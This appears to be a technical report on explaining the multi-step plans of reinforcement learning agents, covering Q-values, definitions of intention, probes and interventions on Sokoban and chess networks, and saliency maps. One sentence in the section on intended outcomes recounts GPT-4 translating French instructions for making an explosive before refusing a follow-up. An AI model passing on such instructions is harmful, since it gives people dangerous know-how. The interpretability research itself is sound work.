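# Explaining the multi-step plans of reinforcement learning agents

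## Agents, policies and the question an explanation must answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Expert-level Go and chess programs have learned this way, as have controllers for robot hands. Rewards often arrive many steps after the actions that earned them, so a well-trained agent may do things that look pointless or wrong at the time. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such behaviour understandable to people, such as a developer looking for a fault or an operator deciding whether to follow an agent's recommendation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

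### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a simple example, a corridor has seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with an exit at square 0, a key at square 1 and a locked door at square 6. An agent starts on square 3 and moves one square left or right at each step. It picks up the key by stepping onto square 1.

The state is the information on which the agent bases its choice. Here it is the square the agent is on and whether it holds the key. The actions are "left" and "right". A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy for a corridor this small fits in a short list, but for a video game or a robot it is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. A trajectory is the record of the states, actions and rewards in one run, in order. A course of action is the sequence of actions alone, whether the agent has taken them or would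 take them. An episode is one complete run, from the start until the agent leaves by the exit or opens the door.

Agent A earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key, and nothing otherwise. Its best option is to move left twice to the key and then right five times to the door. Someone who sees only the first move sees the agent walk away from the door.

Agent B earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. It also starts by going left, and it picks up the key because the key lies in its path. The two agents make the same first two moves. On the third move, A turns round on square 1 and B continues.

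### What a Q-value measures

To compare actions whose rewards lie in the future, an agent needs a way to add those rewards up. The standard method multiplies each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that discounting keeps the total finite when a task could go on for ever and favours rewards that come sooner.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

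Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r₀ is the reward for that action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. E is the average over any randomness in the environment or the policy.

Agent A is on square 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it moves left first, it opens the door on its seventh move. The formula doesn't discount a reward received on the first move, so it discounts the reward on the seventh move six times, and the Q-value of moving left is 0.9⁶ = 0.531. If the agent moves right first, it has to come back and opens the door on its ninth move, so the Q-value of moving right is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore goes left.

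The result depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 1, both first moves have a value of 1 because the agent can still reach the door after a detour, so the Q-values don't favour the shorter route. With γ = 0, both have a value of 0 because only the immediate reward counts. Murphy works through a similar one-dimensional grid and points out that the designer has to choose γ to suit the behaviour they want. Part of the answer to "why did it take the short way?" is therefore the designer's choice of γ.

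A Q-value is also a very compressed summary. A value of 0.531 could equally mean a 53.1 per cent chance of an immediate reward of 1, and it does not show that the plan involves a key or a door.

### Agents with and without a model

A model, in this field, is a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Model-free agents do without one. A well-known example is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every move:

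Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·( r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. The agent shifts its old estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action it can take next.

Suppose agent A starts with every estimate at zero and reaches the door by chance for the first time. This changes only the estimate for the last move, the step right from square 5 with the key. In a later episode the step from square 4 gains value because it leads to square 5, and over many episodes the value spreads back along the route. The estimates settle at 1 for the last move, 0.9 for the one before it, then 0.81, and so on down to 0.531 for the first step left from square 3. Other model-free methods don't use Q-values and instead adjust the policy directly, making actions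 that turned out well more likely.

The trained agent then carries out a sensible sequence of seven moves by comparing two numbers at each square, but the algorithm doesn't require it to represent that sequence. A plan, by contrast, is a sequence of possible future actions that the agent represents, evaluates by their predicted consequences and uses to guide its behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained without a model contains a plan anyway.

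Other agents search with a model before they act, which Murphy calls decision-time planning. The agent simulates possible futures, scores them, takes the first action of the best one and then starts again from the new state. In the corridor, a search seven moves deep covers 128 sequences of lefts and rights, and only one opens the door. Larger problems have far more sequences, so practical systems look at only some of them. AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and to estimate who is winning, so it can consider fewer moves and look fewer steps ahead. AlphaZero relies on the known rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learns its own model.

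Some agents use a model only during training, to generate simulated practice runs, and afterwards act directly from the policy without searching. An explanation of an agent's choice should therefore reflect whether the agent uses its model when it chooses an action.

When an agent plans by simulating possible futures, there is more to show the user. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, describes simulations as a form of explanation in themselves, since one can run both the chosen plan and a rejected one and see why the rejected plan came out worse. It also warns that users struggle to follow how a decision emerges from a huge number of simulated futures. Many search methods also contain a random element, so the same agent may recommend a different action in the same position on another run.

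### Four things one may ask to have explained

The "that" in "Why did it do that?" can refer to several things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled the categories of three earlier surveys and counted the papers in each. The table gives its counts for actions, trajectories and whole policies, each with a question from the corridor, and adds behaviour, the category *BXRL* proposes.

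| What needs explaining | A question about agent A | Papers counted by Rachum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it go left from square 3? | 105 |
| One trajectory | Which moves in this episode decided the outcome? | 11 |
| A whole policy | How does it choose in general? | 192 |
| A recurring behaviour | Why does it keep turning round at the key? | no category in the surveys |

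The count for trajectories is surprisingly low for a field that studies sequences of decisions. The Dagstuhl report describes the same gap from the user's perspective, noting that explanations of single actions miss much of what is going on and summaries of entire policies are often too general to help.

Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour as a pattern of action that recurs across episodes. Their example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10 per cent of requests with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. No single recommendation needs explaining, because the song itself is fine. An explanation of the whole policy would make the fault hard to find among everything the system does properly.

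A behaviour measure, written m(π), defines a behaviour precisely. It is any function that turns a policy π into a single number, with higher numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The measure has to concern actions, apply across episodes, allow for degrees and cover only the relevant situations. For tailgating, the measure is the average probability that the policy does anything other than slow down, taken over a fixed set of situations in which the car is close behind another. Calculating it requires no simulation, because it depends only on the action probabilities and not on what happens next.

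The result depends heavily on which situations we measure. Suppose we measure "fetches the key first" by the probability of moving left on squares 2 to 5 without the key. Agents A and B both score 1, even though B has no use for a key. If we instead measure the probability of turning right on square 1 with the key in hand, A scores 1 and B scores 0.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and another that directly concerns multi-step plans. Overtaking means pulling out, speeding up and pulling back in, so a measure built from separate moments has to combine all three. They offer a precise way to say which behaviour the question is about, but have not yet built a method that explains a behaviour once someone has measured it.

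Researchers do not agree on a single classification. Saulières uses three targets (policy, sequence and action). The reinforcement learning group at a Dagstuhl seminar instead proposed two scales, one for how many states an explanation covers and one for how much time. The seminar also led to *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI 2026 artificial intelligence conference, in which Baier, Keane and colleagues add that the decision-making algorithm and the environment may need explaining too. For example, someone puzzled by agent A may not know that the door is locked, so the most useful explanation would describe the corridor.

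### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable agent

There are two broad ways to explain an agent. A post-hoc method explains, from outside, an agent that has already learned, usually a neural network. The alternative, which *TREX* (2026) calls intrinsic explainability, restricts the agent from the start to a form people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes an agent with a readable policy, which schedules work by switching between simple priority rules. One line of its program computes a weighted sum of five features and, if the result is above zero, gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. Available operations raise the sum, and large differences in how long the operations take lower it. A planner can check the arithmetic by hand. The paper leaves studies with people to future work, so whether planners would understand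 the agent better is untested.

Many readable policies are derived from trained neural networks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) recorded what trained networks did in a range of states and fitted decision trees to the records, with at most 1,024 leaves (end points) per tree. On easy tasks the trees did almost as well as the networks. In pole balancing, for example, the tree scored 488 points and the network 500. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward fell from 8,898 to 5,023. Because a tree with a thousand leaves is also hard to read, they pruned the trees. In one lunar landing task, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78 per cent of the network's reward. They used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees on readers. Such tests are expensive, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning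 by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes, although earlier user studies support the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks.

If the tree replaces the network, its readers can see the rule that controls the agent. But when the tree only describes a network that still controls the agent, the description may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the behaviour. The HalfCheetah tree loses over 40 per cent of the reward, so it does not act as the network does.

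Even a perfectly readable policy can fail to show what an action is for. Agent A's whole policy fits in one line: go left without the key and right with it. This rule is complete and correct, but it does not mention the door, so the reader has to work through it step by step to find out what the first step left is for.

### How an action serves an objective

Much early work on explaining reinforcement learning used tools developed for image classifiers, which make one decision at a time. These tools perform feature attribution, which scores how strongly each part of the input influenced the output and sometimes displays the scores as a picture called a saliency map. In their AAAI overview, Baier and colleagues point out that attribution may reveal which features led the network to select an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent would deal with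 the possible consequences. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, make the same criticism for traffic-light control, where a human operator has to decide whether to accept the agent's advice. An explanation of a single time step can fail to reveal a poor decision whose harmful effects build up only later.

Attribution could help distinguish agent A from agent B. It could correctly show that the missing key affected A's first move, since A would have gone right if it had been holding the key, and that the key made no difference to B's. But it might not distinguish A from a third agent that is rewarded just for picking up the key. That agent also goes left on square 3 because it has no key, so its scores could look just like A's, and the operator would still not know whether the agent was about to open a door.

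Classical planning, an older field in which programs build action sequences from an explicit description of the task, can answer this kind of question directly. Its plans can contain causal links, which record what each action makes possible for a later one. For example, a link can show that the agent fetches the key because it needs the key to open the door. Baier and colleagues point to a substantial literature that uses such links to justify individual steps. A policy network takes in a state and outputs action probabilities without causal links, so anyone explaining the agent's first step left has to find its connection to the door another way.

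## What counts as a plan, and how one can be read from a network

Agent A's one-line rule takes it to the key and then to the door. A search through all 128 sequences of moves would produce the same route, so an observer could not tell which method the agent used. Whether an agent has a plan therefore depends on its internal computation, and researchers need a definition of a plan that covers this computation and methods for examining it.

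### Three conditions for a plan

In this report, a plan must meet three conditions, taken from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025): the agent forms it, evaluates it by its predicted consequences and lets it influence what it does. Older definitions also required the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment. The paper drops this requirement because it would rule out model-free networks in advance, and instead accepts any way of predicting consequences.

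An agent that searches with a model meets all three conditions by design, and anyone with access to the program can print the sequence it currently prefers. However, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that MuZero searches again at every step, so it may abandon the sequence it preferred at the previous step.

The one-line rule fails the first condition because it links "no key" to "left" and contains no sequence. An agent that compares Q-values comes a little closer, since each Q-value is a prediction about the future, but it evaluates only single actions.

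Plans are harder to identify in a model-free network, which may form them in its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Some of these networks solve more puzzles when given extra computing time before the first move. Planning would explain this, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might too, so behaviour alone does not show whether a network plans.

### Which outcomes an agent intends

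*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which results of its behaviour an agent intends. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

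In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. A set of outcomes Y gives the agent its reason for choosing π if

E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U, with Y fixed as it turns out under π ]

and no smaller set of outcomes does the same. U is the agent's utility, for which the discounted reward will serve here. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some random circumstances and not in others, but nothing in the corridor is random.

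Agent A's policy of fetching the key first is worth 0.531. Going straight to the right is worth 0, because the agent reaches a locked door without a key. If the agent were guaranteed to have the key when it went right, it would open the door on its third move, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. This is more than 0.531, so A intends to get the key.

Agent B leaves by the exit on its third move, which is worth 0.81. Guaranteeing it the key would not improve its alternatives. Going right forever would still be worth 0, and going one step right before turning back would be worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. B therefore picks up the key as a side effect. The third agent, which is rewarded for getting the key itself, intends to get it, as A does. We can distinguish these two by whether they intend to open the door, which only A does.

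These calculations assume that we know the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If we give each agent the key at the start, A goes right but B still goes left. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that behaves optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain.

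They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course.

The behavioural test can give the wrong answer when an agent changes its behaviour for an unrelated reason. In one exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. The one-line rule also passes the test with the key, since it moves right as soon as it has the key. So an agent can intend an outcome in this sense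 without having a plan.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure instead how close a policy comes to making an event as likely as possible. Their intention-quotient is

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_π is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The denominator is the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent could hardly have affected the event and the quotient means little. For getting the key, A and B both score 1, because both are certain to pick it up. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to vary the scenario. With the key on square 4, B would still head for the exit and score 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do generate such variations when the first scenario is inconclusive,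 but here the first scenario would look conclusive and be misleading.

### Reading routes from a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues used a version with an eight-by-eight board, four boxes and four targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network they examined is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free design from 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates its layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a tick.

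Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network would take the form of information about individual squares. They defined two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction it will be moving the next time it does.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next time.

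Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers can only fill them in once the episode is over.

In the corridor, anyone who could read such labels from agents A and B could tell the two apart before either had moved. Before agent A's first move, the approach direction is "left" for squares 1 and 2, "right" for squares 3 to 6, and "never" for square 0. For agent B, it is "left" for squares 0 to 2 and "never" for the rest.

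To look for the labels in the network, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. For each value k it has a list of weights w_k, and it computes the score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers stored for the square. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the value with the highest score. The smallest probes had only 160 weights, which leaves little room for the probe to solve the puzzle itself. Other probes used a patch of three by three squares. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more.

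As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most instances of a value and is usually right when it predicts that value. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a probe could score well by predicting "never" everywhere.

For the agent's movements, one-square probes on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. The baseline scored 0 on three directions and 0.23 on the fourth. This comparison favours the network, since a single square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings. With three-by-three patches, the baseline rose to between 0.33 and 0.35, and the probes on the network reached 0.87. For box pushes, the baseline scored 0.40 to 0.42 and the network probes 0.92 to 0.93. Even a patch covers only part of the board,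 while the network's memory can combine information from all of it. The gap alone therefore does not distinguish a plan from a well-organised description of the board.

When drawn as arrows, the decoded values mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had a gap. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. The study's main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists of selected examples like these.

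### Extra ticks and altered routes

Bush and colleagues next made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded routes matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from further computation. In copies of the network saved during training, the ability to solve extra levels after a pause appeared at about the same stage as the decodable routes.

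To test the third condition, they changed the routes and watched what the agent did. Adding a probe's weights to the activations for a square,

g′ = g + w_k

pushes the network towards representing value k there. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the weights of untrained, random probes.

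| Layer changed | Agent routes, trained probes | Agent routes, random probes | Box routes, trained probes | Box routes, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as expected if the agent had replanned.

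For agent routes at the third layer, the random probes had an average success rate of 27.8 per cent, but the standard deviation across the five probes was 37.9 points, so some random changes must have diverted the agent quite often. Box routes at the third layer give a lower success rate but a cleaner comparison, because the random probes almost never worked there.

### How the network builds a route

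Probes can locate a plan without revealing how the network made it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that process in the weights of a separately trained DRC network. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map that one of these numbers forms across the board, so there are 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected each one and identified 59 path channels, which show where the agent or a box will move and in which direction. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on two squares and a "right" channel is active on the next two.

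Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can hold the second move in a long-term channel until the first is over, whereas Bush and colleagues' labels record only the next push.

The network builds a route with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

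1. Kernels that respond to the image of the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each segment by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Separate kernels handle turns. These have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the segment and erase it, which leaves room for another route. This is a form of backtracking.
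4. If several directions remain active on one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest is left.

To check the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right, the other right then down. Normally one route soon faded, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

The researchers tested the path channels as a group by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The researchers also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

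This level of detail can correct a plausible explanation. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target first, after fewer ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this timing to get the agent to take the longer route. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so an explanation that the agent compared the penalties of the two routes would sound right, but it would not be faithful, because the researchers found no sign that the path channels track this penalty. The network does evaluate routes in that it erases those that run into walls.

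They also criticise probes, because a probe learns to use anything that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. In tests that tried to make the agent take a different next action, changing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, while changing the activations with a probe worked 20.7 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller for box movements, where changing the channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and using a probe worked 82.5 per cent. The description is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

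### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search. This network sees one position and gives a probability for every legal move. To find positions that are hard to play by rules of thumb, from 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not.

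In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the knight move was no longer good. They then reran the puzzle, overwriting the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the overwritten activations held information the network needed.

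In the middle layers, the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Overwriting it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, even the most sensitive of the other squares had less than a third of that effect, which the researchers measured in log odds.

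They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the later destination back to the first. Removing this single connection sharply lowered the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Information about the seventh was faint but detectable. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Damaging the squares in one line often led the network to choose the other,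 which suggests that it had represented both. This is partial evidence that the network meets the condition that an agent evaluates its plans, though it doesn't show how the network compares them.

### Plans and values that do not decide the action

A common objection to probing is that a probe may find information the network never uses. Interventions answer part of this objection, but chess presents a harder case, in which the network uses a line of play and still chooses a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations of each layer of Leela's network into move probabilities to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final layer did not.

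They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. The look-ahead worked much as usual, in that later moves still mattered to the output and probes predicted the player's following move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

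The look-ahead in these positions did make the right move more likely, but not enough for the network to play it. In one puzzle, cutting the connection that carries information back from the later move lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. An explanation based on the decoded line would describe a real computation but wrongly explain the move the network played. Anyone who decodes a plan therefore has to check that the agent follows it.

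Something similar may happen in agents built on language models. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three models that had to navigate a grid or buy a product in a simulated web shop. They trained probes to rank the available actions by value. In 34 to 58 per cent of the grid situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the better action while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

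This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on correct answers for the task and the models were not. It does not prove on its own that the models held an evaluation and ignored it. Changing the activations in the direction the probe had learned had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success by measuring how activations change when the values themselves change, for example when a cell of the grid is blocked in one version and free in another. Applying those changes raised the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14 to 30 per cent. Action values also fall short of a plan, because they rank the options for the next step without representing the steps that follow.

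In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sequences of actions. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. Their probes of the model's activations recovered plans several steps long. Longer plans were easier to recover before the model wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, the activations mostly encoded the next action.

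They also ran a version of the key problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so fetching the key looked like an intended means to an end. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. So even when there is a door, opening it may be only part of the reason the model fetches the key.

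### Predicting the next actions

One practical test of a decoded plan is whether it helps someone predict what the agent will do. Chung and colleagues compared four Sokoban agents: MuZero and Thinker, which search with a learned model; a DRC agent; and IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

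For MuZero, a predictor that saw only the current state and action was right 40 per cent of the time. When it also saw the sequence that MuZero had explored most in its search, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Since even IMPALA's activations helped, better predictions do not prove that an agent has a plan. The activations may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

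As an alternative, the researchers trained a model of the environment, simulated the DRC or IMPALA agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. When the model was accurate, this worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. Simulation requires no theory of what the activations mean, and it also works for purely reactive agents. A later section discusses such rollouts as explanations themselves.

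Predicting an agent's actions by simulation depends on having an accurate model. Chung and colleagues made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the model, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. These changes generally harmed predictions from the agent's internal plans less than predictions from simulation. A plan made with a poor model is still the plan the agent is using, but an agent inside a poor simulation encounters states it has never seen and may behave oddly.

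The researchers also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward and the agents didn't need to represent it. With inaccurate models, neither plans nor simulations were consistently better at this task. These results limit how useful internal states are to someone who cares about something the reward leaves out.

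### Choosing what to look for

All of this work depends on a person's guess about the form a plan might take. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts by hand, and Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand. If a probe finds nothing, the network may have no plan, or it may store one in a form nobody thought to test for.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide some evidence on how much the guess matters. They built Station, an environment in which several AI agents do research together, gave the agents a trained Sokoban network, and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no web access and no human help. Du and Chung divided the findings of the Sokoban study into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8 per cent.

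The agents generally tested concepts similar to those in the original study, but they had more trouble using them to change the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that routes grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the findings, partly because they settled early on unsuitable concepts to probe for. The original study had been public since 2025, so it may have been in the language models' training data. However, the less successful systems used the same language models, so recall probably does not explain the whole result.

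The range of environments is also narrow. Sokoban and chess both take place on a board, and both networks store information square by square, so researchers had a good idea where to look. The chess results come from difficult puzzles, and the route interventions in Sokoban come from levels designed for those interventions. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A robot controller that works from camera images may have no grid of squares where researchers could look for its next moves.

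## Saliency maps and what they leave out

A saliency map colours the image an agent receives to show how strongly each part affects one output of the agent's network. That output may be the network's preference for an action, the action's Q-value or the value of the state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Developers can make these maps for almost any agent that works from images, including a robot controller with a camera, without guessing where the network might store its next moves. How much a map reveals about a plan depends on what the colours represent, which varies by method.

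### What the numbers measure

The simplest method calculates a derivative for each pixel,

∂f(x) / ∂x_i

where f is the chosen output and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. A derivative of 2 means that a tiny increase in brightness raises the output by about twice as much. The full table of derivatives is called the Jacobian, so these pictures are known as Jacobian saliency maps. The definition is exact, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that following the derivatives tends to lead away from realistic images, and that the maps are hard to read.

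Their own method blurs a small area of the image and measures how much the output changes. The altered image is

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t · (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t) · M(i, j)

Here I_t is the image at time t, A(I_t) is a blurred copy of it, and M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades with distance. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result is sharp everywhere except around that point. If the ball in a game of Pong is there, the agent has less information about where the ball is. The score for the point is

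S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖ π_u(I_1:t) − π_u(I′_1:t) ‖²

where π_u is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before turning them into probabilities. I_1:t is the series of images up to now, and I′_1:t is the same series with only the latest image blurred. If the blur changes the raw scores of two actions from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1.5, the result is ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction. They make a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright area may have pushed the agent towards its action or away from it.

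Object saliency hides a whole object, such as an enemy, and compares Q-values:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

Here â is the action the agent chose and s′ is the state without the object. The score is in units of reward, so a score of 0.3 means the agent's estimate of the reward from the action is 0.3 lower when the object is missing.

An object can affect the expected reward without affecting the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. Object saliency also highlights White's own queen, because White would be much worse off without it whichever move White made.

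To filter out such pieces, Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It first turns the Q-values into relative preferences,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum covers all actions a. The specificity term is the drop in this preference when the piece disappears:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Taking away White's queen lowers all the Q-values by a similar amount, so Δp is small. The relevance term is

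K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the change rearranges the preferences among the other moves. K is 1 if it doesn't rearrange them at all and approaches 0 as the rearrangement grows. Taking away a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, so K falls. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

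S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing its value among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. These shares add up to the output. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) note in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, this explains the output itself and not how it would vary. Take the function f = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so a gradient map gives x₁ more weight. Relevance propagation gives 2 to x₁ and 5 to x₂, which add up to the output of 7.

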